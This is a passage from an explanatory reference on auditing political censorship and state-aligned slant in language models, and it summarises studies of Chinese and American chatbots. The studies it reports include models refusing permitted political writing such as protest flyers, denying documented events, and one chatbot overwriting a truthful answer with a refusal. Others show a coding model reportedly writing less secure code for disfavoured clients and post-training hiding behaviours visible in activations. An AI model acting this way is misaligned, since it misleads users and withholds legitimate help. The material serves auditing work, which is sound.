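The obvious objection is that a government was grading a rival country's products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was acting on a presidential plan that directs it to study Chinese models, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. It also wrote the questions, listed the talking points and used American models as the standard. NIST's summary mentions no equivalent test of whether American models repeat the US government's positions. CAISI did call the results preliminary and say that including a model did not imply endorsement,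 according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates*.

These are good reasons to check the result, but not to ignore it. Pan and Xu, who had no such mandate, found a gap in the same direction with different questions. So did Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, whose *Guided Intelligence* reports tests in several languages of models from ten China-linked companies and concludes that using them increases exposure to official Chinese narratives. CAISI has also published findings that don't fit a simple story of Chinese propaganda, such as its rating of Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English. Anyone with the same questions and list of talking points can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the test.

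### Chinese models in late 2026

Ozerov published the best current survey in October 2026 for Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. Its main comparison covers 25 models: ten Chinese, eleven American and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. They include recent versions of Qwen, Kimi, GLM, Claude, GPT and Gemini. Ozerov asked hundreds of questions about facts, opinions or values, and placed each model on a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

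Recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's latest, tend to endorse official positions rather than refuse to answer, so most of them would show almost no censorship on Pan and Xu's refusal measure. Ozerov lets readers choose whether to count a refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China or leave it out of the average. That choice could considerably change the position of a model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's.

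*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports a very different number for Pan and Xu's questions, using another scoring method. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B the questions in Chinese, and a judge model classified 98 of the answers to 113 politically sensitive questions (87%) as censored. This is compatible with Ozerov's finding if most of those 98 were fluent official answers rather than refusals. But Interpretic did not name the judge model or say whether a person had checked its decisions. The company was also releasing a modified Qwen that scored 4 out of 113 on the same test, so it had as much reason as a rival government to find censorship in the original.

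The split between refusing and endorsing was already visible in 2025. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) put over 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek refused most often. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading, and Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". When RSF asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave nearly identical answers and named her in neither. This suggests the response was prepared in advance, because models normally vary their wording.

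Qwen has attracted particular attention because so many companies build on it. The October CBS News report at the start of this reference lists Airbnb and Uber among Qwen's users, and describes the model as having no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh (a nickname for Xi Jinping that Chinese censors block). It also calls the model "programmed for censorship", a claim about intent that would need evidence beyond the model's answers.

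*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* also describes an earlier survey by SpeechMap, a public research project. In May 2025, SpeechMap found that the downloadable Qwen3 models censored a wide range of criticism of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, but it also occurred in English and, less consistently, in Finnish. Qwen-Max, a commercial model that Alibaba hosts, returned many errors, which SpeechMap took as a sign of another layer of censorship in the programming interface. That is plausible, but services also return errors for ordinary technical reasons.

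Ozerov's most useful results may be about testing conditions. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when he asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in Chinese models. He suspected that models treat the language as a clue about who is asking, so he also tried system prompts that stated a company's location. Telling models they were in the United States generally made them less pro-China.

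Forcing a yes or no answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and models then reasoned more often about which response the tester expected. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software, which lets a model carry out tasks with tools, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less.

No single number describes how pro-China a model is. A programmer in Texas who uses Qwen as a coding agent may see little of the pro-China slant that a student in Singapore gets by asking the same model questions in Chinese. An auditor should report the language, system prompt, answer format and surrounding software with any score, and test the model under the conditions in which people use it.

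### American models and authoritarian leaders

American models have shown a related pattern when users ask for criticism of foreign leaders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

Its researchers wrote seven requests and changed only the country and the target. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether to support the government, and two asked for a justification of violence and a violent limerick. Of the ten places covered, five actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United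 Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent each request five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused to write flyers or limericks 34% of the time for the restrictive countries and 14% for the others. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives some of the results by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers criticising each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, but wrote all five criticising each of Donald Trump and King Charles III. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi, but wrote every one about Turkey's president Erdogan. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political material for any country, so a developer can evidently build a capable model without this pattern.

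With five attempts each, a difference between none and five is hard to attribute to chance, but smaller differences mean little. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of the five flyers for Chile's president and three of the five for Japan's prime minister, a difference too small to show that it was protecting Japan.

When an American company's model refuses to write a flyer criticising the Thai king for a user in Australia, it may be out of caution on behalf of people who might hand out the flyer in Bangkok. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited danger to the user rather than any merit of the government. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Other explanations the models gave fit less well with caution. Some models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer about Trump without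 mentioning it. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and says it cannot determine whether training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the difference. It calls the effect "censorship-by-proxy", but its study contains no evidence that any government or developer wanted it.

The type of request also seems to matter. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often models complied with requests involving 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and with requests involving harmless claims. Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, complied with 83% of the China-critical requests and 70% of the harmless ones, which looks like general political caution with no special protection for China. Without the harmless claims for comparison, an auditor would see only the refusals of China-critical requests and might take them for censorship. But Opus 5 is a different model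 doing a different task, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic fixed whatever made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse the flyers.

### Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Pan and Xu's accuracy test depends on facts that are hard to dispute, such as Gao Yu's profession and arrest. Other surveys include questions that no record could settle. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* used 250 questions generated from Wikipedia articles, including whether China's use of capital punishment is justified as a deterrent. A model that says yes may be slanted, but it hasn't stated a falsehood, as a model that denies a massacre has.

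Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", a definition that at least makes its viewpoint explicit. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, looked for balance instead. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases on 967 sensitive topics. Balance is a reasonable aim for a question about Taiwan's future, but not for a factual question such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

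Official positions can also be true. Most governments have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Chinese officials often say so. A judge that penalises every overlap with Beijing's statements would mark a model down for stating this fact. CAISI's wording, "inaccurate and misleading", is meant to exclude such cases, but someone still has to decide what is misleading. *InfoOps Bench* counts "Taiwan is a de facto independent nation" as a factual claim, alongside the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. Unlike the Tiananmen claim, which is about an event, the Taiwan claim depends partly on what one means by "nation".

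An auditor can avoid some of this trouble by comparing a model's responses to matched requests, which doesn't require deciding who is right about the issue. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes a request for help organising a peaceful, lawful protest against the Chinese government's rules on online speech, and a matching request about Australia's government. Other versions replace opposition with support. Protesting is more dangerous in China than in Australia, so a difference between the responses for the two countries may still reflect concern for the user. Comparing requests to support and oppose the same government is a better test of political favour, though opposing a government is still riskier than supporting it.

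When testing for narrow falsehoods, auditors are safest asking about well-documented names, dates and events. Questions about values can reveal a slant, but auditors should report those results separately.

### How far to trust the scoring

A survey with thousands of answers needs automatic scoring, and its reliability varies greatly with what the scorer has to decide:

| Survey | What the scorer decides | Method | Agreement with people |
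|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Whether the model refused | Language models tuned separately for each request | 97% |
| Pan and Xu | Whether the model refused | Keywords and a length limit | Over 90% |
| Pan and Xu | Whether the answer is completely inaccurate | Comparison with benchmark answers | 83% |
| *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* | Which of eight categories the answer belongs to | Judge model | 54–57% |

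The last row comes from *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts). People and the judge agreed poorly on the related sorting task, so the paper treats those ratings as rough rankings. This limitation matters because Chinese models have moved from refusing, which software recognises easily, to endorsing, which it often misjudges.

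For the Oversight Board's figure, people first labelled 1,090 answers, and the researchers adjusted the scoring models until they matched those labels. Two reviewers then independently labelled each of 390 new answers without seeing the scoring models' decisions. However, the Board had to define refusal broadly. A reply that gave arguments on both sides but no yes or no counted as a refusal, though some readers would consider it the most sensible answer to "Should I support the government?"

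Scoring errors matter most when differences are small. Pan and Xu's accuracy scorer disagreed with people on 17% of answers, which is more than the measured error rate of any foreign model. A difference between error rates of 6% and 8% is therefore no evidence that one model is more accurate than another. The difference between DeepSeek's 22% and the foreign models' 6% to 10% is probably real, unless the scorer made more mistakes on DeepSeek's answers than on theirs.

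The judge can also be biased. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that describe images, used Claude Opus 4.7 as its main judge. It argues that the bias it found did not come from the judge, because the judge's own descriptions of the test images were accurate. Those descriptions are good evidence that Claude had the facts right, but much weaker evidence that it sorted other models' answers correctly. A better check would be to have people score a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

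### Topics that nobody thought to ask about

Surveys find departures only on the topics in their question lists. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports a test in which a Qwen model gave 26 refusals, 23 of them among its 27 answers about 1989. Without the questions about 1989, the test would have found only three refusals.

Pan and Xu relied less on guesswork by using records of past censorship. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, took ten falsehoods spread by pro-China and state media sources from its own database and tested five Chinese chatbots on them. Both approaches depend on someone having already documented the censorship or the falsehood, and no such record would exist if a developer wanted its model to make false claims about a competitor's product.

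Departures also appear in responses to prompts that aren't about China, which a list of questions about China would miss. CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some often recited China's official positions instead of answering about the country in question, occasionally without mentioning that country at all. Ozerov found that models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks.

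Researchers sometimes discover censorship by accident. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test of how well models understand company reports. Models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, and no other models refused. The usual trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the text. Ralph Lauren's annual report set off two providers' filters because it mentioned business disruption from the Hong Kong protests. At 0.08% of attempts, the refusals hardly affected the benchmark's results, so an auditor who looked only at overall scores would have missed them.

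The company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. These results call for caution because Hirundo sells repairs for open-weight models, it chose the task with the clearest gap out of 11, and nobody had replicated the result by the start of November 2026. Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. If the effect is real, a survey of political questions would have missed it, because it appeared when the model was writing code.

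## Asking the same question in different languages

An auditor can compare a model with itself by translating a question and checking whether the answer changes. A model uses the same weights in every language. If it states a fact in English and denies it in Russian, the weights must contain the fact, so ignorance can't explain the Russian answer. The auditor should repeat the question and ask for details, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. The auditor should also turn off web search, which could supply the fact in only one language.

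### What each pattern of answers leaves open

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, and the Kremlin has promoted the false claim that it did. Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in 2022.

If a chatbot gave the false answer in all three languages, the comparison would give no evidence that the model ever learned the truth. The developer might have trained the falsehood into every language, or the training data might have contained little except state media. To investigate further, the auditor would need access to other models or to the weights.

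If the chatbot was right in English and Ukrainian and wrong only in Russian, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Instead, the Russian training text might contain a lot of state media, the developer might have trained the model differently in Russian, or a filter might apply only to Russian. The model might also be adjusting its answer to a presumed Russian user, or the translation might have changed the question. Across the seven questions, DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to favour Moscow only when people write in Russian, so the Russian training text is the simplest explanation.

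A chatbot might also refuse in English and give the false answer in Russian. Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the same questions in English. Training text full of state media could explain the Russian falsehoods, but it would teach a model to repeat claims rather than refuse to discuss them. The refusals therefore suggest post-training, a system prompt or a filter, though Yandex might have blocked political questions in English because Alice handles English badly. Refusals also don't show that the model can produce the true answer. For Alice, the evidence of that is a video Samokhodskyi recorded, in which the chatbot writes a truthful answer about Bucha and then overwrites it with a refusal.

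In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi calls the overwriting "deliberate, real-time censorship", which is hard to dispute for that answer. The percentages are weaker evidence because there were only seven questions. The 86% is six answers, and DeepSeek's 29% is two. Samokhodskyi also states that the audit's goal is not to prove intent or infer causality.

### How state media gets into models

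A model can answer the same question differently in different languages because of inherited or inserted bias. The model picks up inherited bias from its training text, and the developer may not know about it. Inserted bias is bias that the developer or an operator adds on purpose. The best evidence on inherited bias comes from six connected studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026.

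The researchers first looked for state media in CulturaX, a public training collection. They compared its web pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. There were about 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate, unlike those about political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

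OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the state phrases were in their training text, though not necessarily in state articles, since foreign news reports also quote official slogans.

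For the third study, Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 2 13b on scripted articles, on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about the same topics and dates, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then received the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China. Every kind of Chinese text made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that China is an autocracy and called it a democratic country, while the copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called it autocratic. Comparing scripted with unscripted news separates the effect of the script from the effect of training on Chinese news in general.

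The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. But the experiment can't measure how much state media affects a commercial model, because Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when text probably has more influence.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each answer into the other language so that evaluators could compare the two without knowing which was the original. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Chance would give 50%. Judge models then made the same comparison for four models on a larger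 set of questions. On China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Several of these models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference on the United States or Britain. A general tendency to write more politely in Chinese would not produce that pattern.

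The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every commercial model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

Finally, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that text in the language comes mostly from one country. The same four models answered about 134 questions per country in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the local-language answers were compared with the English ones. In the freest countries, the local-language answers were about the same or slightly less favourable. The result held when Spanish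 or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. The result is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write online.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, some benign. But together the six studies make a strong case that a government can bias a model even if its developer inserted nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no plausible motive for favouring Beijing only when users write in Chinese. A difference between a model's answers in two languages is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the developer intended it.

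### The same tests on newer models

The published audits used models that are now several generations old, so the researchers repeated the audits on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. *Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship with press freedom across the 37 countries.

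*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models reproduce more of the memorised phrases. The comparison with older models is rough, because the researchers told only the newer ones to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, and both changes make a match easier to find. Within each model, however, the researchers tested the state phrases and the ordinary phrases in the same way.

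In the original studies, the judge could compare a refusal with an answer, but the update drops any question that a model refused in either language. In the Chinese–English comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Dropping these questions makes sense for measuring slant, but it also removes those that a model answers in one language and refuses in the other, which an auditor looking for censorship would most want to see.

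### Kimi K2 Thinking

The US government's CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, aligned on average with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. According to NIST, the Chinese result was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set since its first report on DeepSeek, so the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable.

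An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this. Other surveys differ on how much language matters. Pan and Xu found that it mattered much less than a model's country of origin, while Ozerov found large differences between languages in Chinese models. CEIAS reports that switching from English to another language raised the share of answers with significant party framing from 24% to 59%. CAISI has not published a comparable update for DeepSeek's newer flagship, V4 Pro. Its May 2026 evaluation of that model covered only capability and cost.

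Kimi's pattern could come from inherited bias, because Chinese training text contains a lot of state media, while Spanish and Arabic text presumably contains much less of the party's messaging. It could also come from inserted bias, because Moonshot has to satisfy Chinese regulators and its staff may have written the relevant training examples only in Chinese.

Foreign models partly test whether Chinese web text explains the result, because they are also trained on it. In CAISI's earlier evaluation, American models repeated only 2% to 3% of the talking points. The questions were different, but Chinese web text alone still seems unlikely to bring a model to 26%, unless Moonshot used far more of it than American developers do. Post-training probably contributed, either by adding the party's positions or by doing less to remove them than American post-training does.

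### Training text or post-training

Open-weight models allow a more direct comparison, because some developers release both the base model, from before post-training, and the finished chat model. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs from American, French and Chinese companies. They gave each model short scenarios about two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' names, so that a preference for whichever came first would cancel out.

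Favourability to China is measured here in log-odds, where zero means no preference. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This suggests that the slant did not come straight from the pretraining text, because the base model should then have shown it too.

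Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region, but seven companies are too few to rule out chance. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly the other way. Qwen was the extreme case and the only model that ended up clearly pro-China.

The language results don't fit a simple story either. Qwen's chat model favoured China less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English, and less again in French. An auditor who had tested only English and Chinese might have looked for something peculiar to Chinese, when French lowered the score even more. All seven base models, however, were somewhat more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. That is the direction inherited bias predicts, and the differences are much smaller than the 3.06 that post-training added to Qwen in English. (The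 Mistral base model almost never chose either answer, so its score means little.)

Bladon and Bent's title claims more than their test can support. Their scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. Waight and colleagues found their effect mainly in questions about leaders and institutions, which a scenario about an airspace violation doesn't cover. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may also have a slant that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal. All the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two studies are compatible if training text adds a modest slant in one language and post-training can add a larger one in every language.

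*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a different method and also supports the role of post-training. It reports that a Qwen base model and its post-trained version have sharply different internal activity on China-sensitive prompts, even after training has made their activity similar on ordinary prompts. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference.

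Neither study can establish intent. Bladon and Bent point out that when developers train chat models to be helpful and avoid harm, they could unintentionally shift the models' preferences between countries.

Researchers can also check whether a gap comes from the language, the topic or the combination of the two. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models judged the acceptability of conduct in short stories. It used Mandarin stories involving institutions and corruption, the same stories in English, and other stories in Mandarin. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on the Mandarin stories about institutions. The paper attributes this to politically motivated moderation, but bias inherited from training data could produce the same pattern, because scripted state text in Chinese is also most common on political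 subjects.

### Ordinary reasons for a language gap

Translation can change a question. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A model that reads a prompt in that style may continue in the same style, whatever its developer did. When they mixed languages within a prompt, Mistral's chat model responded mostly to the language of the scenario rather than that of the question after it, so the wording of the scenario, which is the longer part, needs the most care. Having native speakers write or check each version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since political terms often lack neutral equivalents.

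Models also know less, or retrieve less of what they know, in languages with little text online. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for official statistics, such as fertility rates, about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. On the British and American questions, average accuracy was 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. Nobody has a reason to censor British fertility rates in Yorùbá, so a gap this large can arise without a political cause. The drop was only 9 points on the Nigerian questions, because the models got just 20% of them right in English.

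The loss also varies between models. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 fell from 28% in English to 24% in Yorùbá, while Qwen3 fell from 18% to 5%. An auditor who asked both models sensitive questions in Yorùbá could mistake Qwen3's weaker ability in the language for censorship.

Small models are inconsistent even across languages with a lot of online text. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about places, people and creative works in 12 languages. Qwen 2.5 averaged 54% in the nine languages with the most online text, but it answered only 5.3% of the questions correctly in all 12. OLMo 2, an American model trained mainly on English, answered 1.7% correctly in all 12. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that models often retrieve the right answer internally and then lose it while converting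 it into the target language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also found that four open-weight models, including the larger Llama 4 Maverick, gave inconsistent factual answers across languages.

An auditor can allow for a model's weaker ability in some languages by first measuring how much accuracy it loses on neutral facts. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines a suitable measure, which is the share of claims a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language. The measure uses only claims the model gets right in English because simple agreement between languages would reward a model for being wrong in both. If a model still gets right 90% of neutral facts when the auditor switches from English to Chinese, but only 50% of equally well-known sensitive ones, weak Chinese would not explain the difference.

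Models may also infer the user's location from the language. Some questions, such as those about the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, have different correct answers in different countries. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models included the American answer about half the time, although it was correct in only about a quarter of cases. Where several countries share a language, the models tended to favour the more populous ones. Auditors should therefore name the country in every question, or they may count an answer that is correct for another country as a falsehood.

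That won't remove the effect entirely, because a model may still adjust its tone or claims to a presumed reader. But guesses about the user's country probably don't explain every language gap. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved their measured political position more than assigning them a nationality did. The questionnaires were machine-translated, so altered wording may account for some of the movement. One way to separate language from presumed location is to ask the questions in both the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) included both, along with English.

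### The same slant in every language

A developer can also train a model to give the same false or slanted answer in every language, in which case comparing languages would reveal little or nothing. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more pro-China than its English ones only 59% of the time. On that measure alone, it would look less biased than Claude Opus or GPT-4o did in the original study. The gap is small because its English answers are already strongly pro-China, describing China's political system with the official slogan "whole-process people's democracy".

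*Cross-Model Audit* catches this by also comparing different models' answers in the same language. It combines the results into a single rating, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. V4 Pro was rated the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of a favourable judgment about 40 times those of the average model. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were more pro-China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions, in both Chinese and English.

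A developer could have good reasons to make a model's answers match across languages, but doing so could hide a slant. von Rad and colleagues trained models to give the same correct answer in every language, and on one test the answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate. Waight and colleagues note that a company could also remove the differences by translating every question internally, which would not remove the influence of state media. An auditor who finds no difference between languages still has to check the answers against the facts and against other models' answers in each language.

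## Comparing hosted, downloaded and retrained versions of one model

Some companies offer a model on their website and also release its weights, so an auditor can ask both copies the same question. If the website refuses and the downloaded copy answers, the refusal probably comes from a filter or system prompt on the website. If both refuse, the weights alone can produce the refusal, although the website may have a filter too. An auditor can also compare two releases of one model to see what the developer changed, or compare the original with a copy that someone else has retrained.

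These comparisons work only if nothing else differs. A company can replace the model on its website without changing the name, and a cloud service may run a compressed copy or add instructions of its own. The auditor should therefore record the date, exact release and settings for each copy.

### Measuring how far a model departs from its peers

In June 2026, Arbabi and Kerschbaum used this design to look for what they call "proprietary alignment", meaning controls a provider uses to make a model's answers serve the provider's own objectives. There is no answer key for such controls, so they compared eight systems with one another. They tested DeepSeek-R1 through both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's, and Llama 4 as both Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. The other four systems were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Mistral Large and Jamba 1.5 Large.

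GPT-4o wrote 100 open-ended questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States and 50 about Meta. All eight systems answered them, and the researchers scored the answers in two ways.

For the first score, a separate program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The deviation score of a system M is its average cosine distance from the other systems, averaged again over all the questions:

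D(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ d(M, k, i) ]

Here N is the number of questions, K is the number of systems (eight), and d(M, k, i) is the distance between the answers that M and another system k gave to question i. Welch's t-test gives the probability of seeing a gap this large between M and the rest if there were no real difference. The researchers called the gap significant if this probability was below 5%.

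For the second score, a judge model rated each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). The researchers subtracted the median rating of the other systems from the target's rating on the same question. The target's score is the median of those differences over all the questions. They used medians because the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. To test significance, they resampled the questions 20,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time.

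The rating scale puts refusal at the top and propaganda at 8, so a model that denies a massacre could get a lower, and therefore better, score than one that declines to discuss it. This is a problem now that most recent Chinese models, as Ozerov found, endorse official positions more often than they refuse.

### What differed between the copies

These are the embedding-based deviation scores:

| System | China questions | US questions | Meta questions |
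|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | **0.056** | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Amazon's service | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Meta AI chatbot | 0.029 | 0.033 | **0.052** |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| The other four models | 0.026–0.029 | 0.025–0.033 | 0.028–0.032 |

On questions about China, DeepSeek's own service was about twice as far from the other systems as any other system was from the rest, while the copy on Amazon did not stand out. Both judge models also scored DeepSeek's service well above the rest on the ten-point scale, by six points for GPT-5.2 and seven for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On questions about Meta, the Meta AI chatbot stood out by 2.75 and 2.5 points, while the open Llama 4 did not stand out.

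The US questions were a control. DeepSeek's service did not stand out on them, as it should have if it were cautious about all politics or wrote in an unusual style.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also repeated the tests with each of the eight systems as the target. On the US questions, the embedding test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI with high statistical significance, but neither judge flagged their answers. The embedding test evidently responds to style as well as content. The researchers recommend using it as a first screen because it takes little compute, then using the judge to confirm the results.

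The Meta result is harder to trace to a cause than the DeepSeek result. Meta AI and Llama 4 Maverick share a model name and architecture, but Meta may have trained the chatbot's version further. The comparison therefore shows that the downloadable model doesn't have the problem, but not whether the chatbot's problem comes from a filter or from further training. DeepSeek's service also had somewhat raised scores on questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing to do with China. A filter triggered by words like "censorship" would explain that, though the study didn't test for one.

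The researchers tested whether their method responds to a known amount of censorship by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers from DeepSeek's service mixed with answers from Claude. DeepSeek's share was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Over 12 passes through the data, both scores were higher for the copies with more DeepSeek answers. A copy trained only on Claude's answers would have made the experiment stronger, since training on any new material changes a model somewhat.

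### What depends on the panel

All of these scores are relative to the panel, which was mostly Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that a different panel could give different results. In a panel of Chinese models, DeepSeek's service might look normal and Claude might stand out. If every model on the panel repeated the same falsehood, the target would stand out only if it answered truthfully. Testing each panel member in turn can reveal one odd model but not a bias that the whole panel shares.

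The method also works better for detecting broad censorship than narrow falsehoods. An answer with one false date in an otherwise correct account of an event would have nearly the same embedding as a fully correct answer. The auditor also has to choose the subject in advance, because the method can only check an existing suspicion.

### Filters around Chinese chatbots

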